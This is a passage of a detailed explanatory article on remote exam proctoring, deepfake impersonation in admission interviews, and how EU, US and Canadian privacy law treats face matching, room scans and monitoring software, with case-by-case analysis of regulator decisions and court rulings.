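The IELTS consortium withdrew from the competition in March because it doubted a fully remote test would be secure enough. It objected to "unproven technologies and practices" and recommended combining digital checks with human supervision at a test centre (The PIE News, *IELTS withdraws from HOELT bid over test security concerns*, 2026). IELTS has a large network of test centres to protect, but by withdrawing it also gave up a chance at a very large contract. In a parliamentary debate in June, the MP Blake Stephenson pointed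 out that Britain does not allow remote-only testing for the driving theory test, and said he had seen people defeat the safeguards with cheap equipment (The PIE News, *MPs slam HOELT as debate over international students continues*, 2026).

The Home Office replies that every way of running a test carries a risk of fraud. The TOEIC case supports this, since the cheating took place in test centres and depended on people who worked there. A remote test would prevent corrupt test centre staff from helping candidates cheat, but there would be no honest invigilator in the room to compare the candidate with the passport photo. Whether remote testing is safer depends on how well the remote checks work, and nobody outside the competition can judge that until the Home Office chooses a supplier and publishes results from testing the checks.

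### Deepfakes in tests and admission interviews

Remote checks now also have to deal with deepfakes, which are pictures or sound that AI generates to imitate a real person. In an interview, a stand-in can use software that replaces his face with the applicant's in real time. He can feed the altered video directly into the call, rather than point a camera at a screen, so that the interview software treats it as coming from an ordinary webcam.

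Face matching alone is a weak defence against deepfakes, because a deepfake is designed to resemble the applicant's photograph. A good one could get a higher similarity score than the real applicant sitting in bad light. Voice cloning would cause similar problems for ETS's method of searching for repeated voices, which might find nothing if a stand-in took 20 speaking tests in 20 different cloned voices.

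Universities interview some applicants by video to check their English and whether they seriously intend to study. UK universities have a strong reason to be careful, because refused visa applications count against them as sponsors. In early 2025 Enroly, a company that runs automated interviews for British universities, said it had found about 30 deepfakes in roughly 20,000 interviews, or about 0.15 per cent, although it could only count the ones it noticed.

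When deepfakes are this rare, most of the people even a good detector flags will be genuine applicants. Suppose 30 of 20,000 applicants use a deepfake, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 27 deepfakes and about 200 genuine applicants, so about one flag in eight will be correct.

Some signs of a deepfake can have innocent causes. A slow connection, for example, can also make an applicant's lips fall out of sync with the sound. An interviewer can ask the applicant to turn her head or move a hand across her face, which some deepfake software handles badly, but this test will become less useful as the software improves. A second live interview would give an honest applicant another chance, and it may be the only one for someone applying from abroad, who can't easily take her passport to the admissions office.

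## What does European Union law allow?

European Union (EU) law allows universities to supervise exams by webcam but makes automated face matching hard to justify. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, forbids the use of biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless a listed exception applies. In the cases below, no university persuaded a regulator or court that compulsory face matching fitted one of the exceptions. Universities that filmed students without matching their faces have had more success with regulators and courts. The AI Act will add duties for exam monitoring software from December 2027.

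Students have challenged online exams in several EU countries, with different results.

| University | Checks in dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Netherlands | Proctorio | Courts allowed it in 2020 and 2021 |
| Bocconi, Italy | Respondus Monitor | €200,000 fine in 2021 |
| International University of La Rioja (UNIR), Spain | Two cameras, with staff comparing faces by eye | Regulator found no violation |
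| Open University of Catalonia, Spain | Automated face matching | €20,000 fine |
| Paris 8, France | TestWe, an automated proctoring product | Judge suspended its use in 2022 |
| Valencian International University, Spain | Automated face recognition | €650,000 fine in 2025 |
| Erfurt, Germany | Automated face matching in WISEflow | Court awarded a student €200 in 2025 |

### When a face check counts as special category data

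Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a university needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract, a legitimate interest or a public task, for any use of personal data. For special category data, it also needs an exception under Article 9. If a university films an exam and a lecturer watches the video, it needs only a legal basis, because a video of a face is not automatically special category data. If software converts the face into numbers and compares them with a reference image, the university also needs an Article 9 exception.

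From January 2022, the Open University of Catalonia, which teaches online, used software to compare students' faces with their identity documents and with pictures taken during final exams. By mid-May it had checked 31,501 students, according to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Resolution of sanctioning procedure no. PS 41/2022*. As its legal basis, the university cited its contract with the students and its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but neither is an Article 9 exception. It argued that it didn't need an exception, because Article 9 covers data used to identify a person uniquely and its software only verified that students were who they claimed to be.

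The Catalan Data Protection Authority rejected the university's argument and applied Article 9 to both verification and identification, because the GDPR defines biometric data as data that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. The law's preamble also mentions authentication, another word for verification, alongside identification. The university's argument was still a serious one. An advisory group of European regulators had distinguished verification from identification in 2012, before the GDPR, and Spain's national regulator, the AEPD, had repeated the distinction in 2020.

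The AEPD's 2020 opinion did not help the university much either. It answered a query about software that records the facial pattern of the person who starts an exam and checks that nobody replaces her. Despite the general distinction it drew, the agency concluded that face recognition in online exams does aim to identify people uniquely and falls under the ban.

Italy's data protection regulator extended the argument to Respondus Monitor, which universities buy mainly to flag behaviour. In September 2021, it fined Bocconi University €200,000 for using the software, partly because it considered that the software processed biometric data without a legal basis. A Milan court later interpreted "biometric data" more narrowly, but in May 2024 Italy's Court of Cassation sided with the regulator on that point.

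Software that only detects whether somebody is in the picture should fall outside Article 9, since it doesn't establish or confirm who that person is. Proctorio's optional Continuity Check, described above, is a harder case because it compares face measurements but does not store them. Deleting the measurements after the exam does not by itself avoid the ban, because even brief use of data counts as processing under the GDPR. A regulator would have to decide whether comparing a face with its own earlier measurements confirms a person's identity, and the Catalan reasoning suggests it does.

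### Explicit consent

Universities most often rely on explicit consent, the first exception on the list. The student has to know what she is agreeing to, agree expressly and be free to refuse. Refusing is hard if she would lose her exam.

At the Open University of Catalonia, students who did not register for face matching got the grade "not presented". The university exempted students who were blind or had a severe visual impairment, a mental disorder or serious mobility problems, and others could ask for a manual check if they justified the request. The university told the regulator that it had not relied on students' consent because that consent might not be freely given, and the regulator agreed.

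The final fine was €20,000, or about 63 cents for each student checked. The Catalan Data Protection Authority treated the number of students and three earlier sanctions against the university as aggravating factors, and the university's impact assessment as a mitigating one. It also ordered the university to change the exams. The university had first proposed to warn applicants more clearly about face matching and refuse to enrol anyone who objected. The regulator rejected this because it would have moved the forced choice from the exam to enrolment. It required the university to let students choose an in-person exam or a live oral exam without biometrics, and to obtain explicit consent from those who still preferred face matching.

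The AEPD took the same view of consent in a later and much more expensive case. MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025) reports that the Valencian International University had broken the GDPR's general principles and lacked a legal basis for face recognition in online exams. *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026), by ANECA, the Spanish agency that accredits degrees, correctly gives the two fines as €300,000 and €350,000, although the total in its headline is wrong. It quotes the AEPD as saying that consent was invalid because students had "no real and effective alternative". The software was the only permitted way to take an online exam.

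Both fined universities are privately run. Spanish law exempts public universities from such fines, so a public university that did the same would normally get a reprimand and an order to stop.

In the Valencian decision, the AEPD decided a case against one university. Some accounts, including Privacy International's *Spain bans facial recognition for online exams* and the title of OECD's *AEPD Bans AI-Based Facial Recognition for Online University Exams in Spain* (2025), present it as a ban on face recognition in all Spanish university exams. The AEPD's reasoning would apply to any university that makes face recognition compulsory, but a university that offered a real choice would have a different case.

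It is less clear how good the alternative has to be, which matters a lot for international students. The Catalan regulator said it must not be "particularly burdensome". An exam hall in Barcelona may be a fair alternative for a student who lives nearby, but a student in Hanoi would need a flight and probably a visa to get there. She would have a real choice only if the university also offered a remote exam without face matching, such as the live oral exam. Under the Catalan order, the student chooses between the two alternatives, so the university couldn't force her to go to the exam hall.

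### Public interest and published photographs

A university can also invoke a "substantial public interest", and preventing exam fraud is a plausible one. But this exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate and include safeguards for the people affected. The Catalan Data Protection Authority found that no Spanish law authorised universities to process biometric data for online exams. Because data protection is a fundamental right in Spain, the legislature would have to pass a statute to authorise it, and a university regulation would not be enough.

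The regulator also doubted that face matching was necessary. It accepted that the software could be effective against impersonation, but pointed out that the university had examined its students by other means until January 2022. Only 31,501 of the 75,024 students enrolled that semester had gone through the face check. That proportion is weaker evidence than it seems, because many courses had no final exam that required an identity check. The university's earlier practice is stronger evidence, although it doesn't show that the older methods caught as many impersonators.

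The University of Erfurt also invoked the public interest exception in the lawsuit over its WISEflow exams. According to the student who sued, the university changed its justification several times. Its privacy notice cited the public interest and the state's higher education law. In court, the university cited a provision of the state's data protection law, then argued that the student had made her biometric data public, and finally that she had consented.

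The Higher Regional Court of Thuringia rejected all three exceptions in November 2025. It accepted that holding exams during the pandemic served some public interest, but ruled that the university did not need to use biometric data without students' explicit consent, because it had other ways to hold exams.

The university argued that the student had consented by choosing, from five options on a form, to take her exams at home with her own webcam. The other options included an exam on campus for those without a suitable webcam or internet connection, and withdrawal until exams could be held normally. The court ruled that neither choosing where to sit the exam nor letting the software take a reference image was explicit consent to face matching. The university should have explained the biometric processing and asked her to agree to it specifically.

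This part of the judgment is narrower than the Spanish decisions. The student had never expressly agreed, so the court did not have to decide whether those five options left her free to refuse. Under the Spanish decisions, a better consent form is no use if students who don't sign it can't take the exam, which a university that reads only this judgment might miss.

The argument about published data relied on Article 9, which allows the use of data that a person has "manifestly" made public. The student had posted photographs of her face on Instagram since 2015. The court replied that she had published photographs, from which somebody else could produce biometric data, but not the biometric data themselves. If the court had accepted the argument, anyone with a public profile picture would have lost the protection of Article 9 for their face.

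### What the Erfurt student won

The student took 12 remote exams, some of them for practice, between June 2020 and February 2021. Her similarity score never fell below 99 per cent, so the software never flagged her. She claimed at least €1,000, but a lower court dismissed her claim in October 2024 because it did not think she had proved any harm. The higher court awarded her €200. Some press reports misstate what else it decided, so the table lists its main findings.

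| The student's complaint | The court's finding |
|---|---|
| Face matching without an exception under Article 9 | Unlawful |
| Distress during the exams | €200 in damages |
| Loss of control over her biometric data | No damages |
| An unlawful automated decision | No violation |
| Transfer of data to the United States | Not proven |
| Missing contracts with the companies that processed the data | Probably a violation, but no further damages |
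| Access to private files through the browser lock | Not proven |

The student had feared that moving her head would lower her score and make the examiner suspect her of cheating. The lower court thought she would have felt the same under ordinary video supervision. The higher court disagreed, reasoning that a human supervisor starts an investigation after seeing something suspicious, whereas this software could trigger one by itself, which left the student feeling at the mercy of the technology. Under this ruling, the fear of a false alert can be enough for damages, even if the student is never flagged.

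The amount was low because the court considered the distress minor. The student was afraid only during the exams, an alert would have led to a review rather than a penalty, and she had probably got used to the software after several exams without an alert. An international student might argue that her fear was greater because she could also lose her visa if she were found to have cheated, but the court did not consider such a case.

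The judgment is less convincing on loss of control. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled that losing control of personal data can itself justify damages, even if nobody misuses the data. The Thuringian court held that the Erfurt student had no control left to lose, since anyone on Instagram could have measured her face. She had argued that this would have been illegal, and that the university could not benefit from the possibility that others might break the law. The court agreed that it would usually be illegal, but said that loss of control means being unable to prevent illegal use. On this reasoning, most students with public photographs could not claim for loss of control of their face data, although they could still claim for distress or financial harm. Little money was at stake, since the Federal Court of Justice had suggested about €100 even for data published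 permanently on the dark web.

The student also has to pay 80 per cent of the legal costs, because she won only a fifth of what she asked for. Without outside funding, a student could lose money on a case like this even if the court agreed that the university had broken the law. A complaint to a regulator costs nothing and can change the exams for everyone, as in Catalonia. But regulators don't always agree with courts. The University of Erfurt said that the state's data protection commissioner had reviewed its exams and found no violation.

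### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Erfurt student argued that an alert was such a decision, because even an unfounded suspicion could damage her relationship with the university. The court disagreed, because a score below 99 only started a review by the examiner.

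In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 more broadly in a case about credit scoring. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. By analogy, a similarity score could count as an automated decision if examiners almost always followed it. Nobody established that examiners at Erfurt did so, and the student never had a low score.

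The argument would be stronger against a product that locks a student out or ends her exam without human review, as some suppliers' descriptions suggest their products do. It might also apply if staff approve flags without watching the recording. The Duolingo experiment described above shows that even when people do watch, their decisions can depend heavily on the software. The written procedure is therefore only part of the evidence for a court, and it would also help to know how often reviewers disagree with the software.

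### Monitoring without face matching

Universities can defend online proctoring much more easily if it doesn't include face matching. In 2020, the student councils of the University of Amsterdam sued to stop the university from using Proctorio. They lost in the district court and again on appeal a year later. The courts accepted that supervising exams was part of the university's public task. The university did not need an Article 9 exception because Proctorio was not matching faces there. These privacy rulings are separate from the discrimination complaint that Robin Pocornie later brought against Amsterdam's other large university.

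UNIR, a private online university in Spain, shows how a university can make its monitoring lawful while keeping much of it. It switched off face recognition in June 2021, a month before the AEPD formally warned it about the practice. Staff then compared students' faces with their identity documents by eye. For the exams in early 2022, UNIR also required a second camera, usually a phone, to show the student's hands, body and screen. Students who refused faced a mark of zero, according to complaints summarised in the AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*.

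A student association and 11 other people and groups complained. They objected to filming in students' homes, where family members might appear, and some said that students at high medical risk could not choose the exam hall. Another group of student representatives defended UNIR, writing that online exams saved students time and travel costs and that only about ten students supported one of the complaining associations.

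The AEPD closed the case. It distinguished between storing a picture of a face for a person to check and using software to turn the face into a biometric template. UNIR stored pictures for a person to check but did not create templates, so it could rely on its public task rather than consent. The software also searched the pictures for forbidden objects, but a trained person reviewed each alert before the university made any decision.

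On two points, this decision seems more favourable to universities than the evidence justifies. Students had seen a notice on a registration screen that the software would create a biometric model of them. UNIR called this an error, and the agency accepted certificates from the supplier, SMOWL, that no such processing took place. The agency also states that UNIR had updated its impact assessment before using the second camera. But inspectors found no mention of a second camera in the assessment that UNIR had cited in February 2022, and UNIR sent the updated one in May, after the exams.

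Even after this decision, there are limits on what a university may film. The agency had earlier told a student who asked that a 360-degree scan of the home could interfere with her privacy and that of anyone living with her. UNIR's second camera showed the workspace and did not have to sweep the room, which may help explain the different result. The University of Granada banned proctoring tools in May 2020. Its students showed an identity card in an ordinary video call, and lecturers had to warn them in advance so that they could keep the exam out of the private parts of their homes.

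A French judge was also stricter, and in December 2022 the administrative court in Montreuil suspended the University of Paris 8's use of TestWe for distance-learning exams. The judge had serious doubts that the monitoring respected the GDPR's rule of data minimisation, under which an organisation may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. The order was interim, so it did not settle whether TestWe was lawful. But it shows that a university's monitoring can be challenged under the GDPR's general rules as well as under Article 9.

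If a university relies on its public task to justify the processing, a student also has the right, hardly mentioned in these cases, to object for reasons related to her own situation. The university must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A student whose involuntary movements cause flags, or who shares a room with someone at risk of persecution abroad, would have a specific reason to object. She might still have to sit the exam in another way.

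### Sending recordings outside the EU

The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A university can usually send data to a country that the European Commission considers to protect data adequately. Otherwise it needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses approved by the Commission. Letting a proctor outside the EEA watch a recording that stays stored in the EU also counts as a transfer.

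Many universities bought American proctoring services around July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which many companies had been sending data to the United States. The Italian regulator found that Bocconi University had sent students' data there without adequate safeguards, and prohibited further transfers until it had them.

At Erfurt, a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon ran the face matching. The student argued that her data had gone on to the United States, but the court found that she had not proved this. It added that a transfer to the parent company would not have caused her additional harm, because of the photographs she had already posted. The judgment therefore gives universities little guidance on whether using an American group's European subsidiary solves the problem of data transfers to the United States.

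In July 2023 the Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which replaced Privacy Shield. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025. The Framework covers American companies that certify that they follow its rules, and a university can check whether its proctoring company is certified. Certification only addresses the transfer of data to the United States, so the university still needs an exception that allows it to measure students' faces.

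### Exam monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. It classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and detect students' prohibited behaviour during tests. High-risk systems are allowed, but suppliers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it. Universities will have to assign trained staff to that oversight, keep the software's logs for at least six months and tell students that it is being used.

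An automated proctoring product that flags suspicious behaviour clearly fits this description. Face verification is a less clear case, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes software that only confirms a claimed identity. This exclusion would cover a face check at enrolment or at a residence door. In an exam, though, sending a stand-in is prohibited behaviour, so repeated face checks to detect one probably count as exam monitoring. The education list does not include taking attendance.

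These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a student who is wrongly flagged must rely mainly on the GDPR, equality law and her university's own rules.

Spain's accreditation agency, ANECA, has been asking universities for some of this work before the law requires it. In a circular of October 2025, it reminded rectors that exam monitoring is a high-risk use and that Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. This is a written account of whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the university will do if something goes wrong. In February 2026, before the postponement, ANECA announced that it would approve official degrees that use biometric tools only if the university proves it has registered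 such an assessment with Spain's AI supervisor. The legal duty will not apply until December 2027, but if ANECA keeps this requirement, universities that use these tools may have to complete the assessment sooner to get their degrees accredited.

This pressure could be more effective than a fine, because an accreditation agency can ask questions before a university starts using the software, whereas the Valencian fine came after the exams had taken place. But if a university copies its supplier's assurances about bias into the assessment, registering the document won't make them more reliable.

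One part of the Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A Spanish university could not use software that infers nervousness from students' faces and treats it as a sign of cheating. In guidance for schools published on 30 November 2026, the AEPD (2026) also lists emotion recognition among the systems prohibited for pupils.

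Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers software that infers whether students are interested or attentive, but not software that tracks where an exam candidate is looking. A gaze flag can therefore be legal even if it is weak evidence of cheating. In a system like the one in Nanjing's lecture halls, counting raised heads does not in itself involve inferring an emotion, but scoring each student's interest in the lecture from her face would probably be illegal in the EU.

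### Would the proposed GDPR changes make face checks easier?

The European Commission has proposed a new exception to Article 9 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The exception would allow biometric verification when the person concerned keeps sole control of the biometric data or the means needed to use them. The AEPD welcomes the idea, according to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026). The EU had not adopted the exception by early December 2026. It is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties.

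The exception would cover a phone that stores its owner's face data and sends the university only confirmation that the check succeeded. It does not clearly cover the system Erfurt used, in which an outside service compared the pictures. Software that measures the face on the student's own computer falls between the two, because the data stay with her, but she doesn't have sole control of the means of verification if the university requires the software and chooses its settings.

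Giving students more control over the check also makes it easier for a dishonest student to defeat it. If a student registers her sister's face on her phone, for example, the phone will approve her sister. The exception would therefore probably be more useful for logins and doors than for detecting stand-ins in exams.

The Spanish regulator has become somewhat more open to biometrics at doors, although the law has not changed. On 3 December 2026 it published a guide to biometric access control, which it announced in a press release (AEPD, 2026). The guide starts from the position that not all biometric systems carry the same risk. A university that wanted face readers at a residence would have to check whether a less intrusive method worked equally well and document the answer, because convenience alone would not justify the readers. But the existence of cards would not automatically make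 the readers unnecessary, since students can lend their cards to each other.

According to El Derecho, the guide also says that explicit consent can be valid if people have a real alternative, which need not be identical to the biometric system. But a university that offers an alternative good enough for everyone, such as a card, could find it harder to explain why the face reader is necessary. For some sectors, the agency thinks consent is not enough and wants lawmakers to set out precisely what is allowed. The guide covers physical access and does not reverse the agency's decision on the Valencian exams.

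### Students who live outside the EU

The GDPR protects a Nigerian student in Lagos who enrols online at a university in Madrid. It applies to the processing of personal data by an organisation established in the EU, wherever the processing takes place and whatever the nationality or residence of the people concerned. The AI Act's rules for organisations that use high-risk systems will also apply to the university. It can't use a face check on students abroad that would be unlawful for students in Spain.

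The student in Lagos can ask the university for a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. The copy should include her exam recording and any similarity scores, if the university still has them, although the university may have to protect the privacy of other people who appear in the video. She can also complain to the Spanish regulator and sue in a Spanish court. She has these rights without a visa or an EU address, but they are harder to use from Lagos, particularly if she doesn't speak Spanish.

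The GDPR covers a university with no establishment in the EU if it offers courses to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Advertising to students in Germany and charging them in euros would be much stronger evidence of offering courses in the EU than accepting an occasional European applicant, which is not enough. A webcam exam may count as monitoring even if the university never advertised in the EU, so a Brazilian student living in Lisbon could have a claim under the GDPR against an American university that films her at home. If she takes the same exam in São Paulo, she will usually have to rely on Brazilian or American law.

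## What protection do students have outside the European Union?

Outside the EU, a student's protection depends on where she is, where her university is and sometimes whether it is public or private. China and Quebec require an alternative to face checks, while most American universities can probably make face checks compulsory. Nationality rarely matters, so an international student usually has the same privacy rights as classmates on the same campus. A student who takes the exam from another country is more likely to have no law to rely on.

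The table compares the main rules for a university that wants to match students' faces.

| Place | Consent or an alternative | Who can enforce the rule | Does it reach foreign students? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | Neither, in general | Education Department; courts, against public universities | Yes on campus, only partly abroad |
| Illinois | Written consent, but most universities are exempt | Anyone affected can sue | Yes, if they are in Illinois |
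| Ontario | Notice, but not consent | Provincial privacy commissioner | Yes |
| Quebec | Express consent and an alternative | Provincial privacy commission | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Usually explicit consent and an alternative | Data regulator and courts | Yes, including abroad |
| India | Usually consent, from May 2027 | Data Protection Board | Yes in India, only partly abroad |
| Australia | Usually consent under federal law; state laws vary | Federal or state regulator | Yes |
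| China | Usually separate consent, and an alternative | Internet regulator and courts | Yes in China |
| New Zealand | No general consent rule, but a strict necessity test | Privacy Commissioner and a tribunal | Yes, including abroad |
| Brazil | Specific consent or another exception, such as fraud prevention | Data protection authority and courts | Yes in Brazil |

### The room scan at Cleveland State University

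The United States has no general data protection law, so the best-known American challenge to remote proctoring relied on the Constitution. Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, argued that a room scan violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government.

In January 2021 Ogletree objected to a course rule that let staff ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed the rule three days later. But on 17 February, about two hours before a remote test, the university's testing service told Ogletree by email that a proctor would be checking "your surroundings". Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around and there was no time to put them away.

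When the proctor asked for the scan, Ogletree showed the bedroom to the webcam for less than a minute, perhaps only ten seconds. The proctor testified that she saw no tax documents, but other students taking the test could see the scan, and an outside company kept the recording.

In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that the room scan was a search. The university had argued that room scans were routine and that no other student had objected. The judge replied that a common practice can still invade privacy, and that people can't normally use a camera to see into a bedroom without an invitation. The university also cited a 1971 Supreme Court case that had allowed compulsory home visits to people on welfare. The judge found that case too different, partly because Cleveland State applied its rules unevenly and students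 could not tell what would happen if they refused.

A search is lawful if it is reasonable, so the judge then weighed four considerations:

- **Privacy:** The law protects the home especially strongly, and Ogletree was an adult who had not given up that protection by enrolling.
- **Intrusion:** The scan was short and Ogletree controlled the camera. But the notice was also short, and the pandemic left few other ways to take the test.
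- **The university's interest:** Both sides agreed that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim.
- **Effectiveness:** Cleveland State offered little evidence that scans worked. Ogletree pointed out that students could still leave the camera's view and look at notes in another room.

The judge ruled that the scan was unreasonable because the only factor clearly in the university's favour was its interest in preventing cheating. A different university might have won if it had announced the scans before students enrolled, offered an exam hall as an alternative and shown that scans reduced cheating. Those steps would have made three of the judge's objections much weaker.

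In December 2022 the judge barred Cleveland State from making Ogletree do a room scan unless it offered him a reasonable alternative or got his express consent. The judge refused to extend the order to other students because there was no evidence that anyone else had objected. Ogletree could not get damages because the US Constitution shields state institutions from such claims in federal court.

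### Why the ruling protects few students today

Cleveland State appealed the ruling, and the appeal ended in December 2023, according to the court records website PacerMonitor. The ruling was vacated "for procedural reasons", according to Benne's *The Constitution and Online Exams*. A vacated ruling binds nobody, although another judge may still find its reasoning persuasive. A district judge's decision does not bind other courts even while it stands, so the case was never settled law, although articles published in 2022 often present it that way.

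Benne also points out that the court never decided whether Ogletree consented by doing the scan. In a future case, a university would probably argue that a student who picks up the webcam and shows her room has agreed to the search. Benne wants courts to consider the unequal power between students and teachers, and to require that the student knew she could refuse. At Cleveland State, even the proctor did not know of any policy on refusals. She testified that if a student had refused, she would have let the student take the test and informed the professor.

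Even if other courts adopt the reasoning, it will protect only students at public universities, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private organisations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* suggests that the case could still influence what private universities consider acceptable. It also notes that the court did not decide whether continuous webcam monitoring at home would be lawful.

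An international student living in Ohio could use the same argument as an American classmate. A foreign student who takes the test at home in Vietnam probably could not. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, because he had no voluntary connection to the United States. Enrolment at an American university is a connection, but it might not be enough.

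Other American protections can also exclude people abroad. In *Charlton-Perkins v. Univ. of Cincinnati*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, protects only people in the United States. The man who sued was an American citizen who had applied for a job while living in Britain, so the limit depended on his location, not his nationality.

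### What the federal student-records law leaves open

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers almost every American university because it applies to institutions that receive federal education funds. It protects foreign students too, including those who attend online. If a university or its proctoring company keeps a recording of a student's exam, the recording is normally part of her education record. She can ask to see it, and the university must let her within 45 days. The university may not destroy the recording while her request is pending, so asking early helps a student who disputes a flag.

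FERPA mainly controls who can see a record and does little to limit what a university collects. Its regulations list facial characteristics and voiceprints among the data that can identify a student, but they don't require consent before software measures a face. A university can share recordings with a proctoring company without the student's consent if the company does work that staff would otherwise do and the university controls how the company uses the data. FERPA sets no general limit on how long the university or the company may keep a recording. If a proctor watches live and nobody records the session, there may be no record for the student to see.

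Students can't sue under FERPA, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2002. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can in theory withdraw a university's funding. This penalty is so severe that it is hard to use over one student's exam.

FERPA also has an exception that affects only international students. The law does not stop a university from giving the government the information needed to monitor student visas. The exception covers enrolment and visa status, and applying it to an exam recording would be hard to justify.

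Some states go further. Since 2023, California has required companies that proctor exams for schools and universities to collect, use and keep only the personal information strictly necessary for the service. An Illinois law has cost testing companies the most money.

### How universities escaped the Illinois biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private organisations to get written consent before they collect biometric data and to publish a policy on how long they keep it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, as Lopez and Hasan (2026) explain in *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act*.

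The Act exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal financial privacy law. Universities have used this exemption successfully, because many of them lend money to students. In *Powell v. DePaul University* (2022), a student claimed that DePaul, a private university in Chicago, had used Respondus Monitor to collect biometric data without written consent. The student argued that DePaul's business was education, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claim. It ruled that a university only needs to be "significantly" engaged in financial activities to qualify, and that DePaul was, because it took part in federal student aid programmes and made loans.

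This result is hard to justify on privacy grounds. The same court noted that a university counts as complying with the federal financial privacy rules if it complies with FERPA. DePaul was exempt from a law that requires consent for biometric data because it is subject to financial rules, which it can satisfy by following a student-records law that has no such requirement.

The exemption is not automatic. In 2022, judges refused to dismiss claims against two other universities, the Illinois Institute of Technology and Lewis University, because the facts before them did not show that the universities were significantly engaged in lending. The judge in *Daniel Fee v Illinois Institute of Technology* (2022) noted that no Illinois appeal court had yet interpreted the exemption, so federal judges had to predict what the state's courts would decide. Students had sued Lewis and Respondus in the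 same case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Online College Exam Takers See Facial Scanning Lawsuit Trimmed* (2022).

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act does not cover state agencies, which include most public universities. A student in Illinois may therefore have a constitutional argument against a public university or a claim under the Act against a private one. A private university that lends enough money may be exempt from the Act, in which case its students may have neither.

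### Claims against proctoring and testing companies

Students have had more success against the companies. Respondus agreed in 2023 to pay $6.25 million to people who had used Respondus Monitor in Illinois, according to Top Class Actions' *Veiga, et al. v. Respondus Inc* (2023). Each person was expected to receive about $50. The settlement covered anyone, including international students, who was physically in Illinois during the exam, except students at the state's public institutions. A student who took the exam in Mumbai could not claim, even if enrolled at a university in Illinois.

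Respondus settled without admitting that it broke the law, and the settlement doesn't establish that its software did. In *BIPA Settlement*, a message to its Illinois customers, Respondus says that its software never stored biometric data on its servers and that the company would probably have won the case. But it had already spent more than $1 million on legal costs, and people had sued nearly a dozen of its university customers. The settlement shows that a right to sue can put pressure on a company even before a court examines the merits.

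Pearson, which runs test centres and remote exams, agreed to a larger settlement of $18.2 million over palm scans and face comparison, according to Claim Depot's *Pearson Testing $18.2M BIPA Class Action Settlement*. Lawyers could ask for up to $6.9 million of this. Pearson also denied wrongdoing.

Future claims will probably be worth less. Illinois courts used to treat each scan as a separate violation, so a company that checked a student's face 60 times in an hour could in theory have owed her $60,000 for negligence alone. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery, which would be $1,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

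Two decisions from August 2026 could also help proctoring companies, although neither concerned an exam. In *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the financial exemption covered a company that checked callers' voices for the brokerage Charles Schwab. The court relied on a federal rule that treats "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions" as closely related to banking. A proctoring company could argue that it also authenticates people and that an exam is a nonfinancial transaction. But the court exempted Nuance only for its work on financial transactions, and flagging a student for looking away is not authentication.

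The other decision concerned face data that Samsung's photo app created and stored on users' phones. The same appeals court ruled that Samsung did not possess or collect the data by supplying the app, because the data stayed on the phones, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). Proctoring software that measures faces only on the student's computer might therefore fall outside the Act. A student could reply that Samsung's app did not report its users to anyone, whereas proctoring software uses the measurements to flag students to their university.

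Being in Illinois may not be enough for a claim either. In May 2026 another appeals court rejected claims by Illinois callers against Amazon's cloud business because the alleged conduct did not happen in Illinois, as Mealey's reported in *3rd Circuit Panel Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Voiceprint Class Action* (2026). A proctoring company that processes all its exam data outside the state could try the same defence.

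### Canada

In Canada, provincial law covers most public universities. Ontario's privacy commissioner investigated McMaster University's use of Respondus Monitor after a student complained, and published the findings in February 2024. The commissioner accepted that the university had authority to proctor online exams and needed to collect personal information to do so. Ontario's public-sector privacy law did not require students' consent to that collection.

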